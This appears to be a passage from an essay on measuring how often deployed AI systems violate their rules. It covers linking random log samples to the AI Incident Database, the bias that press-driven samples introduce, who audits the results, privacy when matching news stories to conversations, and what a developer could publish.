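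The known violations must come from a source that doesn't depend on publicity. Suppose a developer uses a list of 100 violations, 30 of which it learned about from newspapers. All 30 are in the database, along with two of the other 70. The developer would calculate a recording probability of 32%, when the 70 cases it found independently suggest about 3%. Its estimate of the total would be too low by a factor of 11.

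A developer that can draw a proper random sample of violations can already estimate its own violation rate from that sample, so it doesn't need the database. Linking the sample to the database is useful mainly for estimating what the sample doesn't cover, such as earlier years whose logs no longer exist, or competitors that share no data. The analyst then has to assume that the recording probability is the same as in the sample. That would be risky for a competitor that gets far more press coverage, or for a month when AI agents are in the headlines. Repeating the linkage every few months would at least show how quickly q changes.

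Like multiple systems estimation, this method suits severe violations better than everyday ones, which the databases hardly ever record. If the database records one in five cases where an agent damages another company's systems, 100 known cases are enough to estimate that share roughly. Those 100 cases would be hard to find, because a random sample of conversations would contain hardly any. The developer would have to search its logs for signs of such damage and check how many known cases the search missed.

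### Who would need access to what

A developer could do all this with its own staff. The AI Incident Database is public, so the developer can compare the entries with its own logs without sending any conversation outside the company. But the developer has an interest in the result, and it could define violations narrowly, choose a lenient grader, or publish the figure only when it looked good.

An outside auditor could reduce these risks by drawing the sample herself, choosing the graders and agreeing in advance to publish whatever she found. A government body could do the same if the law or the developer allowed it to inspect logs. Legally required incident reports wouldn't be enough, because they cover only the most serious cases rather than a random sample of violations.

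Database editors could help by recording the model's name, the date of the conversation and a share link when available. Without the model's name, an auditor couldn't tell which developer's logs to search.

Matching creates a privacy problem that random sampling does not. Reviewers can read a sampled conversation without knowing who wrote it, but a news story about a chatbot and a suicide usually names the person. Anyone who matches the story to a log therefore learns whose conversation it is, and may be able to open everything else that person wrote. The developer could reduce this risk by having a small team do the matching inside its own systems, showing the team only the relevant conversation, and releasing only totals. Even totals can identify someone if a category contains one case, so the team should merge small categories. For the most sensitive cases, the developer could ask the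 user or the family for consent, though those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

Some conversations will be missing from the logs, including any that users deleted out of embarrassment. Both the violation count and the exposure should exclude these conversations, and the published rate should apply only to use the developer can see.

Waymo can publish more than an AI developer because its records are less private. Researchers can download its mileage by location and a list of the federal crash reports used for each figure, then repeat the calculations. An AI developer could publish the size of its sample, how often each rule applied, the number of confirmed violations, the grader's error rates and the version of the specification, but not the conversations. To check the grading, a second team would have to visit the company, judge several hundred of the same conversations without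 seeing the first team's verdicts, and report how often the two teams agreed.
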